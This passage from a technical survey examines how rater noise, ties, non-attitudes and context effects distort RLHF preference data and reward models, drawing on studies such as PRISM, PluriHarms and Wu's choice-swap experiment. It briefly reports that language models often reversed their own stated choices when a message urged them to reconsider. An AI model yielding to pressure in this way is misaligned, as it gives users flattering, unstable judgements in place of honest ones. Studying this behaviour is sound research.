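One source of information is who gave each label. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each rater a reliability β:

P(A over B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

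Here β is 1 for an ideal rater, 0 for someone who clicks at random and −1 for someone who systematically picks the worse response. Between 0 and 1, it is the reciprocal of the noise scale. An older method, Crowd-BT, gives each rater a constant slip rate on top of the Bradley-Terry probabilities. When the two responses' rewards differ by 4, a rater with a β of 0.5 and a rater who slips 10% of the time both choose correctly about 88% of the time. When the rewards differ by 8, the rater with a β of 0.5 is correct 98% of the time and the one who slips is correct 90% of the time.

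Shejole and colleagues alternate between estimating the rewards and estimating each rater's reliability, β. They start with a guess at the rewards, calculate how closely each rater's choices follow that guess, and then recalculate the rewards with more weight on reliable raters. Shejole and colleagues fix the overall size of the rewards because the choice probabilities depend only on β times the gap between two options' rewards. Reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves those probabilities unchanged, so the choices alone can't be used to tell whether the majority of raters is reliable or adversarial.

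A larger problem is that the method can mistake unusual taste for unreliability. Thirty raters in world 4 always prefer the warm response to the accurate one. If each rater labels many such pairs, the best fit gives those 30 a negative β, and their votes for the warm response then count as evidence that the accurate one is better.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses a table for each rater instead of a single number. The table gives the probability that the rater chooses each label, given the true preference. The method estimates the tables and the true preferences together, so it doesn't penalise a rater for getting many ambiguous pairs. It then removes pairs it classifies as ties. Since a rater's table is the same for every pair, it describes slips better than errors that depend on the gap.

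Ghafouri and colleagues propose judging raters by how consistent their own answers are. A developer would check whether a rater gives the same answer on another day, with different wording or with the responses in a different order, and give more weight to labels from more consistent raters. This protects people with unusual but steady tastes. The developer could also flag any comparison on which many raters contradict themselves, since the question itself may be the problem.

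Raters also differ in how they use a scale. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) studied scores from 0 to 100 that 1,394 people in the PRISM dataset gave to responses. The method fits a slope and an offset for each person to convert the reward model's output into their scores. It then pulls the slope and offset towards the average, more strongly when there is little data on that person. This cut the typical prediction error by 8.58% compared with using one conversion for everybody. Most of the gain came from the offsets, which account for some people giving higher scores overall. An offset cancels out when a person compares two responses, so we can learn little about noise in choices from this part of the gain.

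*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lets the noise vary between responses by giving each one an average value and a spread, as in Thurstone's full law. To estimate these separately, it adds two yes-or-no labels per response, which record whether the response's value exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. A response that passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time must have an average value of 1 and a spread of 1. If it passed the low threshold only 69% of the time, the average would still be 1 but the spread would be 2. In the experiments, these labels came from other reward models and AI judges, so the results may partly reflect how those systems score responses.

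Khorasani and colleagues use raters' stated strength of preference to estimate noise that varies between prompts. They train five auxiliary language models, each with a fifth of the prompts held out, and measure the reward gaps these models imply on the prompts they haven't seen. When the gap on a prompt is smaller than the stated strength suggests, a small network learns to give similar prompts a larger noise scale. The final model, trained with these scales and a correction for length, beat ordinary direct preference optimisation on 65.3% of 800 prompts, compared with 56.6% for the same method with a constant noise scale. A reward model judged both comparisons, so the improvement may not carry over fully to human judges.

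It's also unclear how far the fitted scale measures rater noise. The paper proves that, without the correction for length, prompts whose responses vary more in length can get a larger scale even if nothing else differs. About 97% of the HelpSteer3 training prompts had only one pair of responses, so the network has to estimate the noise for each prompt mainly from similar prompts.

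## Indifference, missing opinions and options that cannot be ranked

Raters sometimes prefer neither of the two responses. Their labels then aren't errors, because calling a label an error assumes that the rater preferred the response they didn't choose. Suppose a user asks for a wedding toast, and a rater has to choose between a funny one and a moving one. The rater may pick more or less arbitrarily for at least three reasons.

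- The rater likes both toasts equally. This is indifference.
- The rater has no view on wedding toasts and picks one only because the task demands an answer. Such an answer is a non-attitude.
- The rater cares about humour and about feeling, but can't say how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. Neither toast is better in this rater's eyes, and they aren't equal either. Economists call such preferences incomplete.

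In each case, a forced choice produces the same record, a vote for one of the toasts.

### The small-improvement test

A rater who can't choose between a funny toast (A) and a moving one (B) may be indifferent or may be unable to compare them. Removing a clumsy repetition from A produces A+, which the rater agrees is slightly better than A. An indifferent rater values A and B equally, so they must value A+ more than B and should choose it. A rater who couldn't compare A with B may still be unable to choose, because removing the repetition doesn't help them weigh humour against feeling. In Savage's example, a child couldn't choose between a bicycle and a pony, and still couldn't after the bicycle gained a bell, so the child was not indifferent between them.

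Real choices are noisy, so A+ may not beat B every time even if the rater is indifferent between A and B. If A and B have the same value and the noise scale is the same for both pairs, A+ should beat B as often as it beats A. A rater who chooses A+ over A 95% of the time, but over B only 52% of the time, doesn't meet both conditions. However, A and B could still be equal in value if the noise scale were about 37 times as large when comparing humour with feeling, so choice shares alone can't distinguish options that are extremely hard to compare from options that have no ranking.

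The test also doesn't help much in detecting non-attitudes. Someone with no opinion might choose A+ because the correction gives them a reason to choose something, or might keep clicking at random.

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, looked for incomplete preferences in an experiment on choice under uncertainty. They worked out the set of choices consistent with broad classes of complete preferences, and treated choices outside it as a sign that the person couldn't rank the options. Choices that conflicted with standard expected utility theory often fell outside this set. The results suggest that people deliberately randomise for three reasons: indifference, incomplete preferences, and hedging (spreading one's bets).

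### What a forced choice adds to the data

Preferences are complete if, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent. A forced choice is stricter, because the person must pick one option even when indifferent. As Regenwetter and colleagues point out, the shares for A over B and B over A then add up to 100% whatever the person thinks. If forced choices fail a test based on strict rankings, the person's preferences could therefore be incomplete or contain ties, rather than be intransitive. Five options have 120 possible rankings without ties, but 541 if ties are allowed.

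*The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* describes a similar problem in research on perception. When modelling forced comparisons, researchers usually assume that people can always tell which of two stimuli is stronger, but when modelling same-or-different judgements, they usually assume that people can't if the difference seems small enough. If the second assumption is right, some answers in forced comparisons must be guesses.

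An indifferent person's guesses often produce cycles. For any three options, their majority choices have a one in four chance of forming a cycle. Five options contain ten sets of three, so on average two and a half of those sets form a cycle. Only 120 of the 1,024 possible combinations of winners among five options contain no cycle, so an indifferent person produces at least one cycle 88% of the time.

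People with weak preferences have nearly the same problem, because a small sample often gives the wrong majority when the true share is near one half. Suppose someone's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with true shares of 55% for A over B, 55% for B over C and 60% for A over C. With five comparisons per pair, the majorities form a cycle about 22% of the time. With 101 comparisons per pair, they do so about 4% of the time. If the first two shares were 80%, five comparisons per pair would produce a cycle only about 0.5% of the time.

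The number of cycles is therefore a poor measure of intransitivity. In the experiment with 18 students, Regenwetter and colleagues found three data sets that fitted weak stochastic transitivity well even though four of the ten sets of three gambles in each had cyclical majorities. Two others had only two cycles each but violated it significantly. A developer who dropped raters for producing cycles would often drop people who saw little difference between the responses.

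### When people could answer "indifferent"

Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2012), in *Behavioral variability of choices versus structural inconsistency of preferences*, let people say they had no preference between two gambles. According to the data description in R Documentation's *regenwetter2012*, there were three sets of five gambles, and each person saw every pair within a set 45 times. That makes 450 answers per person for each set.

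They tested whether each answer could follow a ranking that may contain ties and may change between answers. If such a ranking puts A above C, then B must be below A or above C, because it can't be level with both. So the shares must satisfy

P(A above C) ≤ P(A above B) + P(B above C)

This condition would detect someone who used "indifferent" to mean "I can't compare these". In the toast example, such a person might rank A+ above A 95% of the time but always answer "indifferent" when comparing either version with B. The condition would then fail, because it would require 95% to be at most 0% + 0%.

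Regenwetter and Davis-Stober found that people's choices were consistent with changing rankings of this kind, and concluded that researchers should work on models compatible with such rankings instead of developing new intransitive ones. The variability and apparent cycles in these experiments can therefore be explained without intransitive preferences, even when people can report a tie. The result is weaker evidence about inability to compare, because the gambles came from the classic experiments on intransitivity, where options differ in simple ways, and two gambles with similar prizes and odds are much easier to compare than a joke and a tribute.

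### Reward models with ties

Two old extensions of the Bradley-Terry model allow for ties. Write g for the reward gap r(A) − r(B). In the model that the statisticians Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, a rater reports a tie when the perceived difference is smaller than some threshold η. With logistic noise, this gives

P(A wins) = σ(g − η)

P(B wins) = σ(−g − η)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

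Davidson's model of 1970 instead treats the tie as a third option, with a weight of its own:

P(A wins) = e^r(A) / D

P(B wins) = e^r(B) / D

P(tie) = ν × e^((r(A) + r(B))/2) / D

where D = e^r(A) + e^r(B) + ν × e^((r(A) + r(B))/2), and ν controls how common ties are. Setting η or ν to zero gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

The two models differ in what happens when a developer discards ties. In Davidson's model, the remaining choices follow Bradley-Terry exactly, so the estimated gap stays correct. In Rao and Kupper's model, discarding ties exaggerates the gap. With a gap of 1 and η at 0.69, A wins 58% of comparisons, B wins 16% and the rest are ties. Without the ties, the odds for A are 3.7 to 1, and a Bradley-Terry model would estimate the gap as 1.31.

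Neither formula fits world 2 of the bread example well. A tie button there would record 40 votes for A, none for B and 60 ties, but both formulas predict at least an occasional vote for B whenever the gap and the tie parameter are finite. They can approach these numbers only if the gap and the tie parameter grow without limit.

### Two pools that split evenly

Suppose 100 raters choose between the two toasts, and each toast gets 50 votes. In one pool everyone is indifferent and picks at random. In the other, 50 people always want the joke and 50 always want the tribute. The Bradley-Terry loss for both pools is

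−50 ln σ(g) − 50 ln σ(−g)

The slope of the loss with respect to g is 100σ(g) − 50, which is zero only when σ(g) = 1/2. The fitted gap is therefore zero in both pools, and training does not change the language model's odds between the two toasts. This harms nobody in the first pool, but in the second, every toast the model writes disappoints half the people.

With a tie button, the two pools would produce very different data but could still get the same scores. If the indifferent pool recorded 80 ties and 10 votes for each toast, Davidson's tie parameter ν would be 8. If the divided pool recorded no ties, ν would be zero. The score gap between the toasts would be zero in both pools, and only ν would distinguish them. A developer who fits a single ν to the whole dataset loses that information too, so it is worth keeping the number of ties on each pair.

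The next table adds pools in which nobody can rank the toasts or nobody has an opinion. It assumes that people without a preference pick at random and that there are no other errors.

| Pool | Forced choices of A | Reward gap | Choices of A+ over B | Same rater asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All indifferent | 50% | 0 | 100% | often changes |
| Two opposed camps | 50% | 0 | 50% | never changes |
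| Nobody can rank them | 50% | 0 | may stay near 50% | often changes |
| Nobody has an opinion | 50% | 0 | anything from 50% up | often changes |

The small-improvement test identifies an indifferent pool of raters more clearly than it identifies the other kinds of pool. If the pooled share stays at 50% after the improvement, the raters could be split into opposed camps or unable to compare the options, so the developer also needs repeated answers from the same raters.

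### Graded answers

Developers who collect graded answers often discard much of the detail. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, the team behind Llama 3 collected four levels of preference, then treated the top two as the same and dropped the rest. The paper proposes giving each answer a number z between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a tie, and using the loss

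−z ln σ(g) − (1 − z) ln σ(−g)

In the paper's experiments, finer scales improved reward models, and so did adding a certain proportion of ties. But this loss is exactly the same for a hundred ties at 0.5 as for 50 ones and 50 zeros, so it can't distinguish the two evenly split pools. The paper also suggests telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. This gives the label a clear numerical meaning, but raters must then predict other people's choices instead of reporting their own.

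Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the boundaries between answers from the data. Suppose the boundaries are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. The rater perceives the reward gap plus logistic noise and reports the interval in which it falls. For a true gap of 1, the probabilities are

| Answer | Perceived difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | above 2 | 27% |
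| A slightly better | 0.5 to 2 | 35% |
| About equal | −0.5 to 0.5 | 20% |
| B slightly better | −2 to −0.5 | 13% |
| B much better | below −2 | 5% |

The model reduces to Rao and Kupper's when it has only the two middle boundaries, placed symmetrically around zero. Earlier methods set the boundaries or margins by hand. The learned version matched or beat those methods on tests covering chat, reasoning and safety, and its predictions were within one level of the rater's answer about 85% of the time. This standard is lenient, because a prediction of "slightly better" counts as correct when the rater answered "much better".

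The middle answer in this model covers raters who find the responses roughly equal and raters who are unsure which is better. Learning the boundaries makes better use of strength ratings, but a rater who can't weigh humour against feeling still gets the same label as one who likes both toasts equally.

### Answers from people with no opinion

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some survey questions about policy were only weakly related to the answers they had given months or years earlier. Many seemed to have no stable opinion. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, later research suggested that people without an opinion answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that adding a "don't know" option changes the results dramatically.

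Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the same thing happens when people rate AI responses. They accept that comparing two concrete responses can be easier than judging an abstract policy, and that raters often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They are mainly concerned with judgements about values, harm and political neutrality. They divide ratings into four types.

| Type | What lies behind the answer | Proposed treatment |
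|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Exclude it or reduce its weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion, inattention or misuse of the scale | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real taste or value, perhaps not fully settled | Use it for training |

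This scheme has no separate categories for indifference and inability to compare. In the paper's formal version, a rater prefers one response, prefers the other, or has no genuine preference. An indifferent rater would fall into the last group. The advice is to exclude that group's answers, even though a record of indifference can be useful to a developer.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM

To look for these types, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of near-identical material scored by the same person. They found 683 pairs, and in 136 of them (19.9%) the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. But in 71 of the 136, the prompts or responses weren't exactly the same, so a different score could have been justified. They were left with 44 pairs after excluding those 71 and requiring that the same model had written both responses.

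In these 44 cases, the same person scored the same exchange more than once, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They treated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54, as a constructed preference because it can be seen as balanced or as evasive. They treated a reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1, as a measurement artefact.

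The 57% figure for non-attitudes doesn't measure how common they are overall, because the analysis covered only these 44 inconsistent cases and left out repeats with similar scores. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes, but the coding rules made that result likely. Someone who gives a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next may think it perfectly good both times and be unsure how to score something so trivial. The same person might still choose that greeting over a rude one every time.

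### Harm ratings in PluriHarms

The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues compared 673 pairs of ratings from 100 people on seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged that three of the prompt pairs made the same request in different words. The two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the 281 rating pairs for those three. One person scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

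In the other four pairs, one prompt should have seemed more harmful than its partner. In 7.9% of the 392 rating pairs on these prompts, participants rated the supposedly less harmful prompt as more harmful by over 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the large swings on equivalent prompts to constructed preferences and the reversals to non-attitudes, though they acknowledge that unusual values could also explain a reversal. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and, in the other pairs, which prompt should seem more harmful.

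They then used a broader measure of inconsistency to examine how filtering raters changes the verdict on each prompt. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they divided the variance of the rater's scores by the variance expected in random groups of prompts scored by the same person. Raters below the median on this measure gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than those above it. Filtering raters by this measure flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

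The 18.6% figure is hard to interpret. In the paper's simulation with five raters per prompt, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent raters voted and 11 changed when only the less consistent ones did, but the paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to the percentage. Since verdicts changed in both cases, changing who votes can flip a majority without improving the quality of the votes.

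The measure also compares scores for different prompts rather than repeated scores for the same one, so it can count careful distinctions as inconsistency. Suppose there are two themes, each with a mild prompt and a severe one. One rater gives both privacy prompts 60 and both cruelty prompts 90. Another gives the mild prompts 10 and the severe ones 90. The first rater has an inconsistency ratio of 0 and an average score of 75. The second has a ratio of 1.5 and an average of 50, despite applying a steady rule. If many raters resemble these two, the more "inconsistent" ones will seem more permissive only because they recognise mild cases. The 13-point difference therefore isn't strong evidence that unstable preferences bias harm ratings downward.

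### Whether a richer noise model is enough

One reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that a random utility model already covers these cases, because picking at random gives a utility gap of zero and wavering between real considerations gives a gap that reflects their relative weight. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for constructed preferences, but not for non-attitudes or for the effects of wording and screen position.

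Another reply is to add parameters for unreliable raters and difficult items. If 30% of the labels on a pair are coin flips, the effect is the same as reversing 15% of the labels at random, which shrinks the gap between the two responses but doesn't change which one is ahead. Random answers from people with no opinion therefore do limited harm if they are spread evenly across the data. They can do more if they are concentrated on certain pairs, or if people with no opinion tend to click on the first or longer response.

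The richer model can represent these cases, but a share of 74.5% fits a gap of 1.73 with 30% coin flips and a gap of 1.07 with none equally well. Extra parameters help only if the developer also collects the data needed to estimate them. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the four types need different treatments, and that modelling them as different amounts of noise is not enough. This is persuasive when the remedy is to rewrite a question or offer an "unsure" button, because adjusting the loss can do neither. They also argue that inconsistency pushes harm ratings in one direction, but this depends on the doubtful measure above.

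No direct comparison between reward models supports either view. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on filtered ratings, and they call it an open question whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve the result. The full text of their paper concludes that much current practice treats noise as signal, but the conference's listing for it, *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, only raises this as a possibility.

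## Context-dependent evaluation: when the way of asking changes the preference

A rater can have a clear preference every time someone asks and still give different answers, because the way of asking affects how they judge the two responses. In world 3 of the bread example, raters sometimes judge by accuracy and sometimes by tone, and neither answer is an error or a guess. In context-dependent evaluation, the value a person places on a response changes with the other options, the method of answering, the wording and order of the question, or the criterion that stands out at the time. A single fixed score per response can't represent these changes.

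### The other options

Suppose raters split evenly between a funny wedding toast and a moving one, and someone adds a second funny toast almost identical to the first. Under Luce's Choice Axiom, the odds between the original two stay even, so each of the three toasts should get a third of the choices. More plausibly, the moving toast still gets about half and the funny ones split the rest. This is the similarity effect, which Tversky demonstrated in 1972. It can occur without anyone's evaluation changing, because a mixture of strict rankings gives the same result.

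The attraction effect is harder to explain. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto asked students to choose between products, such as beers that differed in price and quality. When they added a decoy, a third product clearly worse than one of the two but not the other, a larger share of students chose the product that was clearly better than the decoy. This breaks regularity, the rule that a new option can't make people choose an old one more often. Every mixture of strict rankings obeys the rule, because any ranking that puts A above both B and the decoy also puts A above B. Varying tastes can therefore explain the effect only if the decoy changes those tastes.

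*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a test of whether language models can imitate individual people's choices, also describes the compromise effect. This effect occurs when adding a third option makes one of the original two look like a compromise, and people choose that one more often.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, write the value of an option as its own value, plus an effect from each other option shown, plus an effect from each pair of other options, and so on. A decoy has a positive effect on the option it makes look better, and a near-duplicate has a negative effect on the option it resembles. The compromise effect comes from two extremes acting together. A dataset of pairs can't reveal this effect, or a decoy shifting choices between two other responses, because both require at least three responses on the screen at once. If raters rank several responses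 together and the developer splits the ranking into pairs, a third response may have influenced each pair, but the pairs don't record it.

Even when a rater sees only two responses, each can change how the rater judges the other. Suppose A and B are equally good, D is a poor imitation of A worth one point less, and seeing D makes A look half a point better. If raters saw all three and their choices were logistic, they would pick A 55% of the time and B 33%. In pairs, A and B would tie, A would beat D 82% of the time, and B would beat D 73% of the time. Bradley-Terry can't fit these pairwise shares, because A and B need equal scores to tie but unequal scores to beat D at different rates. However, the same pairwise shares would appear if A and D were easier to compare, like Savage's two bicycles, so pairs can show that one score per response isn't enough without showing that context is the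 reason.

### The method of answering

In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between two gambles and to put a price on each. One gamble offered a high chance of a moderate prize, and the other a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first but put a higher price on the second. Such preference reversals conflict with procedure invariance, the assumption that different methods of asking reveal the same order of preference.

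Unequal noise may not explain all of these reversals, and their direction varied in the data that O'Donoghue and colleagues analysed. People were more cautious when choosing between a sure amount and a gamble than when valuing the gamble if it had two outcomes, but the opposite was true if it had three. A developer therefore can't expect one fixed correction to turn valuations into choices.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for a similar inconsistency in judgements of chatbot answers. People rated single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared pairs of answers, with "equal" as an option. The table shows how the two methods matched up over 500 comparisons.

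| What the ratings implied | Chose "equal" | Chose the first answer | Chose the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First answer better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second answer better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The methods agreed only 40.6% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance given how often each method produced each result. Most disagreements involved a tie under one method. The methods gave opposite winners in only 14.2% of all comparisons, but that was about a third of the comparisons where both gave a winner. Disagreement between people probably accounts for part of the difference between methods. Even when everyone made comparisons, one person's choice matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit if just one side called a tie.

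Some raters also seemed to use different criteria under the two methods. In one case, the people comparing two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while the people rating the answers marked the denser one down for not following the instructions.

The way people evaluate responses can change which reward model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI system's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people evaluated the results by choosing, the choice-trained model raised the win rate against a reference by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people evaluated by rating, the choice-trained model raised it by 4.3 points and the rating-trained model by 5.

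Neither comparing items nor rating them is better in every respect. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, individual rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when people compared items, but at 0.71 to 0.87 when they rated them. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested AI judges and found that irrelevant but appealing features flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences and only 9% of absolute scores. If people react similarly, they may agree more when comparing partly because they all notice the same conspicuous difference. High agreement would then be poor evidence that the labels measure quality.

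### Wording and order

In 1981 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. Another group saw the same programmes described in terms of deaths, and only 22% accepted the certain death of 400. The result conflicts with description invariance, the assumption that an option has the same value under equivalent descriptions. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the first group's choices would place the certain option's reward 0.94 above the gamble's, while one fitted to the second group's choices would place it 1.27 below.

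Wording affects judgements of AI systems too, as with the rater who scored two versions of the same reactor request at 100 and 0. In a small additional survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, about 13% of raters gave inconsistent scores to prompts that differed only slightly in wording.

Position can affect choices even when the options are identical. Wu recounts an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Odds of four to one would imply a reward gap of 1.39 between identical stockings.

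Randomising the order stops position from favouring one response, but the position effect still acts like extra noise and shrinks the fitted gap between responses. Suppose the true gap is 0.85 and the response on the right always gets a bonus of 1.39. Over both orders, the better response wins about 64% of the time instead of 70%, and the fitted gap falls to 0.56. The effect of wording doesn't average out in this way if every rater reads the same instructions.

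### The criterion that comes to mind

An earlier question can also change people's answers to a later one by bringing a different criterion to mind. In 1948 the pollsters Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit Communist reporters. About 37% said yes when this question came first, compared with 73% when people had just answered whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, presumably because that made them think about equal treatment. This conflicts with the assumption that people give each criterion a fixed weight.

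Labelling instructions could have a similar effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured whether raters favour responses that validate the user's claims. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters preferred the more validating response 10.6 percentage points more often than the less validating one. The difference was 8.6 points in data from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), but only 1.5 in the Community Alignment dataset. The paper attributes the contrast partly to the annotation protocol, but the prompts and raters also differed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the instructions.

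### Why more labels don't remove the effect

Random errors average out as labels accumulate, but a context effect persists as long as the context stays the same. Asking a hundred times as many people the "lives saved" question would give a much more precise estimate of the 72% but would not move it closer to 22%. Retesting people with the same wording could also make the answers look reliable. A reward model that learnt the effect would score well on held-out labels because those labels come from the same interface.

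*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that the conditions of annotation work may also produce temporary emotional states that raters share, which would push many labels in the same direction. If every pair among 100 labels has a correlation of 0.1, the labels give only about as much information about the average as nine independent ones. The paper presents shared states as a hypothesis to test, and notes that attributing a model's behaviour to them would require direct evidence from raters or controlled experiments.

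A developer may still learn what people value from some of this variation. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who calls a value judgement basic if it is meant to apply in all conceivable circumstances and non-basic otherwise. Many judgements about chatbot answers are non-basic. For example, the best reply to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, so someone who prefers different replies for different users is not being inconsistent. Similarly, people in the 1948 poll who thought about equal treatment may have given the more considered answer.

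Ghafouri and colleagues point out that this defence doesn't cover answers that depend on surface wording or screen position. Even when every consideration is legitimate, as in world 3, the choice share depends on how often the labelling task drew attention to each one.

### Swapped choices and the reasons people give

Wu's March 2026 study suggests that developers can't rely on a rater's explanation to learn which criterion the rater used. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After four of those choices, they saw only the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it, and were asked to justify the choice.

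Participants explicitly noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people noticed none. The confidence interval of 86% to 94% is probably too narrow, because it treats four trials by one person as independent. AI raters classified the written justifications:

| Justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the response was not the one chosen | 18 | 9% |
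| Described the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the response on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant had chosen a response explaining how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. The page instead showed a response that wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. People can produce convincing reasons for a choice they didn't make. But the 69 justifications that matched the original response suggest that many people remembered something about what they had chosen, even though they didn't object.

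The study doesn't show whether the first choice was stable, because nobody compared the same two responses again. A participant might miss the swap because they forgot which of two short texts they had picked, yet pick the same one the next day for the same reasons. Someone who had chosen arbitrarily might also miss it. Wu leaves test-retest stability to future work. The 91% also isn't an estimate of wrong labels in ordinary datasets, because ordinary labelling records the original choice without swapping it.

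Replacing people with AI judges wouldn't remove the dependence on context. Wu told 15 language models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine of them accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time when their earlier answer and reasoning were still in view. But when a message correctly stated the model's choice and urged it to reconsider, the median model switched 91.4% of the time.

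### Changing how raters answer

If raters don't choose as the reward model assumes, a developer can try to change how they choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with a driving game. A vehicle loses one point per move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. People learnt these rules, then compared short stretches of driving.

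People who agree on the points can still compare two paths in different ways. Suppose the destination is ten moves away. One path goes three moves towards it and scores −3, while the other goes three moves away but collects a coin and scores −2. A rule based on partial return, the points collected so far, gives the second path a 73% chance of being preferred. A rule based on regret, the loss compared with the best possible play, gives it a chance of less than 1%, because the detour lowers the best achievable total from 40 to 35.

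Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to choose by partial return or by regret. Showing people each path's partial return or regret, or training them to calculate it, made their choices fit the corresponding rule better. Changing the question had weaker effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not move them significantly towards regret. These question groups had only nine people each. In a later version with random tunnels, a question designed to favour a third rule significantly moved choices towards regret instead.

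Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people express preferences and left the underlying reward function alone. This claim is reasonable for the game, because everyone had learnt the same points and the researchers could check whether the fitted reward led to good driving. In most conditions it did so more often than the reward fitted to the control group's choices. But training people to use partial return made their choices fit the assumed rule better and produced a worse reward model, so a closer fit to the assumed rule doesn't guarantee better measurement.

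Raters of chatbot answers have no agreed point system to apply. Asking them which response about bread is more accurate would probably make their choices more consistent and would measure accuracy better, but it would not measure how much they care about accuracy compared with tone. A developer who used those labels as overall preferences would be deciding for the raters how much each matters. The driving results also don't transfer directly, because most chatbot training uses single responses, where the rules for comparing paths largely coincide.

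### Adding context to the reward model

Instead of changing the raters, a developer can give the reward model the context as an extra input. It then scores a response to a prompt given, say, that the user wants a scientific explanation or one for a five-year-old. Pitis and colleagues show that the error in a predicted reward gap is at most the sum of two parts:

error ≤ |g(c) − ĝ(c)| + |ĝ(c) − ĝ(c′)|

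Here c is the true context, c′ is the context the system guesses, g is the true gap and ĝ is the predicted gap. Suppose the true gap between the bread responses is 2 for a user who wants accuracy, and the model would predict 1.5 for that user. If the system wrongly guesses that the user wants encouragement and predicts −1, the bound is 0.5 + 2.5 = 3, which is also the actual error. Misreading the user accounts for 2.5 of the error, so better comparisons within each context would reduce it only slightly.

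To test whether models use context, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of over 20,000 examples in which every preference reverses under an alternative context. A reward model got 51% right without the context, close to the 50% expected by chance, and 86.7% with it. A model trained to use context got 98.5%. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to generate examples that would be easy to judge once the context was known, so these figures probably overstate performance on real requests. On a dataset by other researchers, accuracy was 51.6% without context and 78.7% with the specially trained model.

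Separating contexts also lets a developer weigh how strongly people feel in each one. Suppose accuracy is salient 70% of the time and gives A an advantage of 1, while tone is salient 30% of the time and gives B an advantage of 4. Raters would choose A about 52% of the time overall, so Bradley-Terry would rank A first. But A's average advantage is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, which favours B. This comparison assumes the noise scale is the same in both contexts.

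A context-aware model avoids averaging over situations that call for different answers, if someone identifies the context correctly. It doesn't remove influences that nobody recorded. If raters in every context favour longer responses because of how the screen displays them, the model will learn that preference too.

### Scoring two responses together

Another approach replaces separate scores with a function of both responses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each response a list of numbers. In the simplest version, A has the numbers a₁ and a₂, B has b₁ and b₂, and

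P(A over B) = σ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

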